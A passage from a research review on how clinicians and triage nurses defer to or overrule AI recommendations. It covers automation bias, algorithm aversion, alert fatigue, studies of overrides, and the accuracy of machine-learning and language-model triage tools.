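Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation had not flagged, and as likely to follow directives that other information contradicted. A department cannot assume that a second nurse will catch the first one's errors, at least if both are looking at the same screen.

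### Clinicians given wrong advice

In a simulation suite at Imperial College London, 38 intensive-care physicians each treated six patients with sepsis. They could examine a mannequin, a bedside chart and a vital-signs monitor. They prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI tool, and could then revise their doses. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation. The researchers had written all the recommendations, and in 76 of the 228 trials they made the advice unsafe by setting a dose far too high or too low.

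The physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations. Counting those who asked for a senior colleague's opinion raises the figure to 92%, so about six would have gone through unchallenged. The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which suggests that part of their success in stopping unsafe ones came from a general readiness to reject recommendations.

Several features of the experiment made deference less likely. The errors were extreme, the physicians had already committed to a dose, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively on patients. In one unsafe case per physician, a researcher playing the bedside nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Only two of the 38, both junior, dropped their objection to the unsafe dose.

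*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse when they were given wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

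Some trust was reasonable after ten correct suggestions in a row, but the drop is so large that many readers must have abandoned ratings they would have reached alone. The difference from the Imperial College experiment is probably due in large part to the kind of error, since a physician can spot a tenfold overdose more easily than a mammogram rating that is off by one category.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. The researchers gave half the physicians unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors for three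 of the six cases.

The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on a rubric that covered their diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps. Those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. The loss occurred even though consulting the model was optional. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

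The trial did not include physicians working without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that the physicians would have done better with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 physicians, scores rose when the researchers displayed accuracy ratings beside the recommendations. Part of the problem may be that physicians have no easy way to tell good advice from bad.

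### Learning from contrary evidence

A clinician who uses the same system every day could in principle learn where it goes wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with physicians recruited online. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 patients highly sensitive to a new treatment and the other 30 less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

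The labels did not affect recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the treatment. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

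| | Highly sensitive | Less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels influenced which evidence the physicians gathered. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. The recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups were more informative, but with about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, those rates would often differ by ten points or more by chance alone.

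Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI. This fairly describes what happened, but it does not show how unreasonable the physicians were. They did not know how the labels had been produced and, as Vinas and colleagues accept, probably assumed that someone had validated them. Sixty patients might not have been enough to overturn that assumption. The physicians are harder to excuse in the second experiment, because they rated a useless drug as moderately effective even for the patients the AI had labelled less sensitive.

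Automation may not have been the cause, however. Neither experiment had a group without AI labels, and people tend to overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway. Internet users showed the same pattern in an earlier version of the task that did not attribute the labels to an AI. Although the experiments are good evidence that people trust a classification they are given, they are weaker evidence that people trust it because a machine produced it.

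*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's assistance. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This counts against wholesale copying. But the researchers planted no errors for the physicians to catch, so the result does not show what physicians do when the chatbot is wrong.

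None of these experiments tested nurses at a triage desk, so applying their results to triage is an extrapolation. A recommended triage level one step too low is closer to a wrong mammogram category than to an extreme overdose, so the 83% rejection rate from intensive care is probably too optimistic for triage. Triage nurses can look at the patient, an advantage that the physicians who worked from written cases did not have.

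### Advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A wrong recommendation can also do harm by keeping a nurse from noticing that she is unsure. Triage nurses rarely write "I don't know", but they can repeat a measurement, ask a colleague or set a time to reassess. They are likely to do so only if they recognize their doubt.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 members of the public. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the language model they used almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants who could consult the AI declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for those without access.

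The effect persisted when people saw the advice without asking for it, as they do in a tool like TriageGO. In that experiment, people declined 35% of the questions without AI and 1% with it. In the pooled groups with no money at stake, participants answered 9.2% of the questions correctly with AI and 27.5% without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants with no money at stake rated theirs at an average of 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

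Paying people 10 cents for a correct answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately. They also declined to answer somewhat more often in two of the three experiments that used payments, though still far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that AI advice changes people's willingness to use their own judgment rather than their ability to do so.

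The paper also argues that the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, since the advice was usually wrong. This claim is too strong, because the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone who has mostly had good answers from such tools may reasonably expect a good answer again. The effect of the payments is better evidence of carelessness, since people given the same advice did better when mistakes cost them money.

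The intensive-care physicians reacted in the opposite way. They wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one. Expertise is a plausible explanation, since a physician who knows roughly what the dose should be will be alarmed by one that is far off. The film viewers had little to compare the answer with. A triage nurse could be in either position, depending on how familiar she is with the patient's condition.

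### Why people follow wrong advice

The simplest explanation for deference is that it saves the time and effort of checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. In the Imperial College experiment, eye-tracking glasses showed that even physicians who rejected unsafe advice did little fresh checking. They looked longer at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but did not go back more often to the chart, the monitor or the mannequin. They seem to have relied on the view they had already formed, but a nurse who sees the system's triage level first may not have a view of her own yet. Saving effort is not always a mistake, since a nurse who checks only the recommendations that surprise her may be making good use of a few minutes.

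Workload adds to automation bias by dividing attention. A nurse who is listening to one patient while watching a queue may skip some of her usual checks. She may also make a check and explain away what she finds, or look at information that contradicts the recommendation without taking it in. A computer log could not reveal that last lapse, because it would show only that she had opened the right screen.

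Alerts add to the workload. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, estimates in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Staff must evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. His employer replied that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its tools. The clinical experiments did not vary workload, so they cannot show how much it contributes to automation bias.

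People may also defer because they believe the system knows better. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse who has trained others for years, has noticed that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Experimental support is mixed. Vinas and colleagues expected the AI's labels to have more influence on treatment by physicians who rated it as more reliable, but found no sign of this. They suggest that unstated attitudes may matter more than reported ones.

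Loss of practice takes months or years, so an experiment lasting an hour or two cannot detect it. A nurse who always sees the system's triage level first rarely has to assign one unaided. As her judgment weakens, she becomes less able to recognise and reject a wrong recommendation, and a reliable system makes this worse because she rarely has to disagree with it. If this is right, experience gained before the system arrived should offer some protection, and the very experienced radiologists did resist wrong suggestions better than the others. But experience does not always protect against automation bias, since Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

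### Compliance without belief

A nurse can also follow a recommendation she is sure is wrong. This is not automation bias, because she has weighed the evidence and acted against her own conclusion, usually because a rule or a manager has made it hard to disagree. Fear of liability can have the same effect.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported such a case in June 2023, according to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that a patient had sepsis. She was sure the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood sample the protocol called for, though this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test was negative.

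The medical center, however, told the newspaper that such protocols are recommendations, and that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly violate standards of care. Both accounts could be sincere, since a nurse who believes she will face discipline has the same reason to comply whether or not the rule exists. The negative test does not show that the alert was unwarranted, because sepsis is dangerous enough that a blood test can be worthwhile even when the probability is low. But each test carries more risk for a patient whose leukaemia leaves him prone to infection.

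The *Journal* also cited a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, a nurses' union. Of the respondents, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The survey recorded nurses' beliefs, not how often the algorithm was wrong.

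Compliance and bias look identical in the records unless the nurse has noted her own view. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Beebe already questioned this algorithm, so teaching her to question algorithms would have achieved nothing, but a clear right to override might have changed what she did. Compliance may also turn into bias. Clinicians warned the *Journal* that nurses who face penalties for overriding will rely on the system more over time.

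Pressure to comply can come from a colleague. Adam Hart, a nurse helping in the emergency department of a Nevada hospital, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and triggered a sepsis alert. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

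## Why people overrule recommendations and how often they are right

The dialysis catheter that Hart noticed is an example of private information, a fact that the clinician has and the system may lack. Such information is the best reason to overrule a recommendation. But clinicians also overrule because an earlier mistake has made them distrust the system, because most of its alerts have been false, because they think the decision belongs to their profession, or because they combine its evidence badly with their own. Hospital records rarely distinguish between these reasons. A record might show that the system recommended 3 and the nurse entered 2, but not whether the nurse noticed grey skin or distrusts computers.

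### Losing confidence after an error

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is at least as good as one's own judgment. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which people made forecasts, such as predicting how well business students would do from their admissions data. Participants who had seen a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. After seeing it make mistakes, they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same ones.

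Trusting a tool less after it fails is reasonable. A nurse who has watched a triage system send a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room has learned something about its reliability. But how much less she should trust it depends on how it handled other patients, and she will remember the one who collapsed while hearing little about those the system correctly placed at level 4 and sent home. The aversion lies in holding the system to a stricter standard than a colleague, whose opinion she would probably still ask for the day after the same error.

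De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that researchers have mostly discussed algorithm aversion in forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales, and automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in an aircraft. Every forecaster is sometimes wrong because the future is uncertain, so users see errors that no system could have avoided. Triage has elements of both tasks. A nurse who asks whether a patient is in shock is making a diagnosis, but TriageGO forecasts intensive care, surgery and admission. Some patients with a forecast 3% risk of intensive care will be admitted there even if every estimate is accurate, and the nurse may see each of these cases as a failure of the tool.

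People also value control over the result. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people knowingly gave up some accuracy for control, and were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they had some control over it. None of these experiments involved triage, but if nurses react the same way, the hospitals that let them move one level away from TriageGO's recommendation may make them more willing to accept the tool, as well as limiting how far they depart from it.

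Control is also part of a professional's identity. *Consistency of decision support software-integrated telephone triage and associated factors*, a systematic review by Islam, Sabbe and colleagues (2021), describes general agreement among researchers that software should only support a telephone nurse's decision, and that she should always use her own professional knowledge. A nurse who believes this may feel that she isn't doing her job if she accepts the computer's answer, even when she has nothing to add. The evidence for this motive is indirect, because a nurse who overrules the software to protect her role will usually also have a clinical reason to give.

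### When most alerts are false

A randomized trial in Copenhagen shows how dispatchers can be right about most of the alerts they reject and still miss emergencies by rejecting the others. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analyses emergency calls for signs that somebody's heart has stopped. Early recognition lets the dispatcher guide the caller through giving chest compressions and fetching a defibrillator before the ambulance arrives.

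Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in handling calls. During each call, the software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. In a random half of the calls where the probability passed a set threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the other half, the software only recorded the time of the alert. Dispatchers who saw the alert could ignore it or follow it by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board.

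Between September 2018 and December 2019, dispatchers saw 2,581 alerts, and the software suppressed another 2,661. Blomberg and colleagues used the national cardiac arrest registry to identify the calls about real arrests, then excluded some, such as those where somebody had already started resuscitation. Of the remaining arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. Chance could easily explain this difference (P = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups, and dispatchers gave instructions for chest compressions about equally often.

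If the dispatchers had heeded every alert on their screens, they would have caught the 22 cardiac arrests they missed and recognised the others about 20 seconds sooner. Across all the calls the software processed, it identified 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers identified 77.5%.

Dispatchers saw 2,581 alerts, of which 2,122 (82%) were false. Fewer than one call in a hundred concerned a cardiac arrest, so false alarms outnumbered real ones despite a specificity of 97.4%. When dispatchers suspected an arrest themselves, they were right 55.8% of the time.

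People often respond less to a warning after many false ones, which is known as false-alarm fatigue. These dispatchers had probably noticed that alerts were usually wrong and so gave more weight to what the caller was telling them, which was a reasonable response to the tool they had. The number of alerts is unlikely to have worn them out, since 2,581 in 16 months is only about five a day, and the centre takes some 350 emergency calls daily.

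Alerts that dispatchers doubted were even less reliable, because dispatchers had already recognised most of the real arrests themselves. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often dispatchers were right when they disagreed with the software. Across both groups, they missed 54 arrests that the software had flagged, and they sent less than the full cardiac arrest response in 1,519 calls with false alerts. If those 1,573 calls are all the disagreements with the software, whether or not the dispatchers saw its alert, they were right in about 97% of them.

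The rejections were right 97% of the time, but that alone does not justify them. Under the threshold rule, sending the full response to all those calls would have been better if missing an arrest is more than about 28 times as bad as sending a needless response. Recognising an arrest does not guarantee survival, so missing one is not equivalent to losing a life. If recognition saved one extra patient in 20, each life saved would require about 560 needless responses, any of which could delay help for somebody else. However, the extra responses would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%. That increase seems worthwhile for a service with ambulances to spare, but a dispatcher could hardly have worked this out in the middle of a call.

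The trial does not rule out a small benefit from the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points. Dispatchers may also have learned from earlier alerts and recognised more arrests on calls without one, which would have narrowed the gap. Blomberg and colleagues regret not giving dispatchers more training in using the alerts.

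### Agreement and skill

TriageGO recommends a triage level for every patient, so researchers can compare nurses by how often they agree with it. Taylor and colleagues (2025, *NEJM AI*) did this with 174,648 visits to three emergency departments before and after the tool's introduction. Nurses who often agreed with the tool outperformed it, and nurses who seldom agreed did worse.

Nurses who agree with a tool more often can outperform it, and those who agree less often can do worse than it, even if none of them ever looks at a recommendation. This pattern therefore does not by itself show that the second group should agree more. Suppose there are only two triage levels, the tool is right for 80% of patients, and its errors are independent of the nurses' errors. A nurse who is right for 90% of patients will match the tool when both are right (72% of cases) and when both are wrong (2%), so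 she agrees with it 74% of the time. A nurse who is right for only 60% of patients will agree with it 56% of the time.

Skill is only one possible explanation. Nurses who work when patients are more straightforward will also tend to agree with the tool more and make fewer errors. Comparing the periods before and after a tool's introduction also includes the effects of any other changes over that time, such as in staffing, training and the mix of patients. The tool may well have helped the nurses who followed it, but the study cannot separate that help from their existing skill. A trial could separate the two by having all nurses record a triage level first and then showing them the recommendation for a random half of the patients.

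The manufacturer funded the study, which is another reason for caution. Three of the study's researchers, Levin, Steinhart and Hinson, also list Danaher Diagnostics as an affiliation in the economic evaluation by Levin and colleagues. These interests make an independent trial more valuable, though they do not make the finding false.

### Hotline staff and faulty scores

A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides a better test of whether people overrule the right recommendations, because its software sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied how the staff responded to those errors.

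From August 2016, staff deciding whether to investigate a report saw a score from 1 to 20 summarizing the risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, though staff could still decline it with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault then caused some database queries to return zeros instead of facts about the family. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those displayed.

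Staff overruled the screen's mandatory label, and did not investigate, in 34% of all the cases that had it and 43% of those that had it by mistake. They also caught some scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Many of these decisions seem to have been sound, since more than half of the underestimated cases that staff investigated led the agency to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

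The staff had good information that the score lacked. They had heard the call and could open the administrative records, which still held the correct values. They had also learned to screen calls before the score existed, so they knew how to read those records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well.

Among the high-risk cases that should have had the mandatory label, the share investigated hardly varied with the displayed score. This does not show that anyone noticed a faulty score, because staff who ignored the score and simply read the records would have produced a similar pattern. But the share of such cases investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards, so staff did not ignore it altogether. They probably treated the score as one piece of evidence among several, which would protect them against its errors even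 if they did not detect any.

Two further issues limit what we can conclude from the 43%. A score counts as "mistaken" here if it differs from what the working software would have displayed, but that software could also be wrong about a family. Staff may also decline an investigation for reasons the score does not measure, such as a recent visit to the same family. And they still followed more than half of the mistaken labels.

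The Copenhagen dispatchers had private information too, since they could hear the caller, but they had to act within a minute or two and had no file of correct data to consult. A triage nurse is somewhere in between. She can quickly retake a blood pressure reading but rarely has time to read a long medical record.

### Second thoughts on the telephone

Clinicians revise an algorithm's urgency levels on a large scale in England's NHS 111 telephone service. Call handlers without clinical training take the first call and follow the questions in the NHS Pathways program. About half the callers then go on to an urgent-care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically calls them back and triages them again with different software. The clinician is revising a result that someone else obtained, which differs from a nurse overruling her own tool.

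In earlier work, Sexton's group found that the clinicians had lowered 74% of the levels and raised about 12%. In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) linked 98,946 calls to hospital records for the following 24 hours.

| | Call handler with algorithm | Clinician's second triage |
|---|---|---|
| Calls judged to need care within two hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
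| Share of these who attended an emergency department | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Share of these who entered hospital as inpatients | 9.2% | 18.0% |
| Share of all 7,931 inpatients who were in this group | 82% | 45% |

The clinicians made the urgent group much smaller and roughly doubled the share of its patients who later needed hospital care. They moved a net 50,400 or so calls out of the two-hour group. About 94% of those calls did not lead to a hospital admission within a day, but some 2,900 patients were admitted in that time. As in Copenhagen, people who rejected an algorithm's cautious advice were usually right, but their errors affected a small number of very sick patients.

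Not all of the 2,900 were errors, since many patients who need a hospital bed can safely wait more than two hours for it. Sexton and colleagues found that 63% of the inpatients whom the clinicians had judged able to wait more than six hours left hospital within a day of admission. The clinicians' assessments of the most urgent patients are more worrying. Emergency department staff judged that 3,003 patients needed immediate or very urgent care. The call handlers had said that 52.5% of these patients needed care within an hour, but the clinicians had said so for only 23.2%.

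The figures for emergency department attendance make the clinicians' judgment look better than it was. People are more likely to go to an emergency department if someone has just told them to, and the clinician's advice was the last they heard. Admission is a fairer measure because hospital staff decide on it, but the clinician's advice can still influence it because patients generally have to attend before they can be admitted.

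The odds that a patient who needed admission had received a non-urgent level also varied by clinician. They were about 16 times as high with some clinicians as with others, even after Sexton and colleagues excluded the most extreme 5% of clinicians and adjusted for patients' age, symptoms and other characteristics. The average for all clinicians is therefore a poor guide to how far a service should trust any one of them to lower a level.

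There is little direct evidence on telephone nurses who overrule their own software. Islam and colleagues found only seven studies that met their criteria. In three of them the nurses were free to overrule the software, but none measured how this affected the results. One of the seven gave 119 descriptions of low-urgency calls to nurses at four call centres that each used a different program. The share of callers they sent to an emergency department ranged from 22% to 44%. The nurses differed as well as the programs, but the range suggests that a nurse could often agree with one program about a caller and have to overrule another.

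### Counting the same evidence twice

A clinician can have useful information that the system lacks and still make a poor decision by combining it badly with the system's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) examined this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. The radiologists also saw an AI's estimates for some patients, the clinical history for some, and both for others. The AI was given only the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues measured correctness against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

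The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, which shows that they had useful information that the AI lacked. An ideal combination of the AI's estimates and the radiologists' own would have been more accurate than the AI alone or most of the radiologists.

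On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's estimates helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI was uncertain, and when the radiologist was already confident that there was no abnormality.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how each radiologist updated her opinion. In simplified form, it is

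$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{AI's likelihood ratio}) + d \times \log(\text{her own odds})$$

The radiologist's own odds are those she would give without the AI, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the AI's estimate points towards an abnormality. If she combined the evidence correctly, she would give full weight to both the AI's estimate ($b = 1$) and her own odds ($d = 1$), and would use a likelihood ratio that allows for what she already knew. In the best-fitting version, $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, so radiologists gave nearly full weight to their own opinion and about a quarter of the proper weight to the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues call this pattern automation neglect.

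In a hypothetical case, a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's estimate reflects something she did not see and has a likelihood ratio of 10. Combining the two should give her about 71%, but with the weights from the experiment she reaches only about 35%. If she recommends treatment only when she is at least 50% sure, she will overrule a correct recommendation.

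The other mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of what the radiologist had already seen, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality, the AI estimates this patient's chance at 30%, and the radiologist has noticed a shadow and thinks the chance is 50%. Because 30% is higher than 10%, she takes the AI's estimate as further evidence of disease and raises her own to about 59%. But if the AI usually gives a much higher figure when such a shadow really is disease, an estimate of only 30% is a reason to doubt that this shadow is disease, and she should have lowered her estimate.

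In the model, underweighting the AI could not by itself have made it harmful, because a radiologist who adjusts an estimate too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. The harm comes from radiologists counting the X-ray twice and so adjusting too far or in the wrong direction. This helps reconcile the experiment with the evidence on automation bias, because a person can give an AI too little weight overall and still make an error by following it when its prediction is uncertain.

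Agarwal and colleagues considered whether fear of liability might explain the results, since it could make radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it. This explanation does not fit, because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent.

The explanation is less certain than the main result. Agarwal and colleagues registered the experiment in advance, but not the procedure for estimating and choosing between these models. They judged answers against expert opinion because most of these conditions have no definitive test. No patient's care depended on the answers, although bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference and participants performed about as well as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays.

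Triage nurses can double-count evidence when they agree with a system as well as when they overrule it. Suppose a patient's fast heartbeat worries a nurse and the system also recommends an urgent level. The agreement may reassure her, but it adds little evidence if both judgments are based on the same heart rate. She can hardly correct for this unless she knows which inputs the system used.

### What triage nurses say

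In interviews, nurses mostly explain why they distrust triage systems in general, rather than why they would overrule one for a particular patient. For *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 emergency nurses at two Shanghai hospitals. The nurses expected AI to speed up decisions and make triage more consistent when staff are tired. But they doubted that it would classify complicated cases correctly and were unsure where its role ended and theirs began. One nurse said that she and her colleagues did not refuse to trust AI, but "we do not know what its judgment logic is".

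That nurse's objection is a reason for caution, but nurses can't use it to tell which recommendations are wrong. The doubt about complicated cases is more useful because it helps a nurse decide when to check a recommendation more carefully. However, eight of the 18 had never used such a system, so some of these worries were predictions and not based on experience.

In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 162 triage nurses in nine Shanghai hospitals who had all used the same AI triage system for at least three months. The system recommended one of four levels, and the nurse could accept, question or override it. Nurses viewed the system more favourably if it suited their work, if they found its reasons understandable, and if they felt able to question or overrule it without blame. The last two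 associations were about equally strong.

A right to overrule may make nurses more willing to use a system, which would be consistent with the experiments on control. The survey cannot establish this, because nurses who already liked the system may have felt less afraid of it. It also measured only attitudes and intentions, not how often nurses overruled the system or whether they were right.

Clinicians who find a system unhelpful can also stop consulting it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, describes a pilot of SHAKED, a tool built on several large language models, in the emergency department of a large referral hospital. The tool was safe to introduce, but clinicians used it steadily less over the four-week pilot. This decline may not reflect algorithm aversion, since clinicians could have tired of a novelty,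 found that the tool took too long, or learned that it rarely told them anything new. A count of overrides would miss the decline, because a clinician who no longer opens the tool has no recommendation to reject. If only enthusiasts keep using it, the override rate may even fall, which a manager could mistake for growing trust.

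## How accuracy and transparency change deference

Whether clinicians keep consulting a tool depends partly on how often it is right and how easily they can tell when it is wrong. Developers address these by making tools more accurate and more transparent. Both changes can lead clinicians to defer more often, which helps patients only if the additional recommendations they follow are mostly correct.

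### How accurate current systems are

Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, asked 574 triage nurses at six New York hospitals to predict whether each adult patient would need admission. Over two months, the nurses were correct for 81.6% of 46,912 visits. A machine-learning model trained on earlier visits to the same hospitals was correct for 86.7%.

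Both figures are less impressive than they look, because the hospitals admitted only about a fifth of these patients. A rule that predicted discharge for everyone would have been right about 80% of the time. When set to flag everyone with at least a 30% chance of admission, the model identified 70.8% of the admissions, compared with 64.8% for the nurses, and raised fewer false alarms.

When Nover's team counted the nurse's prediction as a vote alongside the model's, accuracy was 86.2%, slightly lower than the model achieved alone. They infer that the nurses' predictions added nothing. But the model already had much of the nurses' judgment, because its inputs included their written notes and the triage levels they assigned, and triage level was one of its three strongest single predictors. The yes-or-no vote also left out how confident the nurse was, although Nover and colleagues cite an earlier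 study in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they were confident.

Language models can give urgency advice directly to the public, but their results are more uneven. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then varied details such as race and sex across the 60 texts and collected 960 responses. In each response, the tool had to choose one of four urgency levels, ranging from staying at home to going to the emergency department. It was right in 93% of responses about patients who should see a doctor within weeks, but it rated the case as less urgent than it was in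 33 of the 64 responses about clear emergencies (52%).

Those 64 responses concerned only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers also ran 128 tests on four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, and the tool undertriaged none of them. Across all six conditions, the error rate was 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often real users would get dangerous advice, because the researchers chose the mix of conditions. The results are more useful for showing that the tool recognized textbook emergencies but often missed those where the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop.

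*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticizes the test for making the tool answer with a single letter and not letting it ask questions. Language models can behave differently when they pick a letter than when they answer in their own words, which is a good reason not to treat 52% as the failure rate in ordinary conversations. The criticism matters less for hospital software, which usually has to assign one triage level.

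Other tests on invented cases have similar limits. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* used only 50 cases, some of them clinically similar, and did not test whether the models could ask for more history or detect distortions in a patient's account. It calls for studies of actual patients that link the models' recommendations to what happened afterwards.

The wording of a record can also change a recommendation. Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center used records from two US hospitals to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival but only one of whom later deteriorated. They asked several language models which patient in each pair to see first. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that the models did well above chance when the records were neutral. Describing the patient who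 later deteriorated as a frequent visitor to the emergency department reversed the choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatizing phrases did more harm than neutral phrases for the same fact. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

A nurse may not catch these errors, because stigmatizing language in records also skews clinicians' decisions (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, *Artificial Intolerance*, 2026). If the same language has influenced both her and the system, their agreement will falsely reassure her.

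### Why a better system can be a worse partner

A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but its users have less reason to look for them. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this trade-off with a recruiter deciding whether to interview a candidate. A nurse deciding whether a patient is critically ill faces a similar choice.

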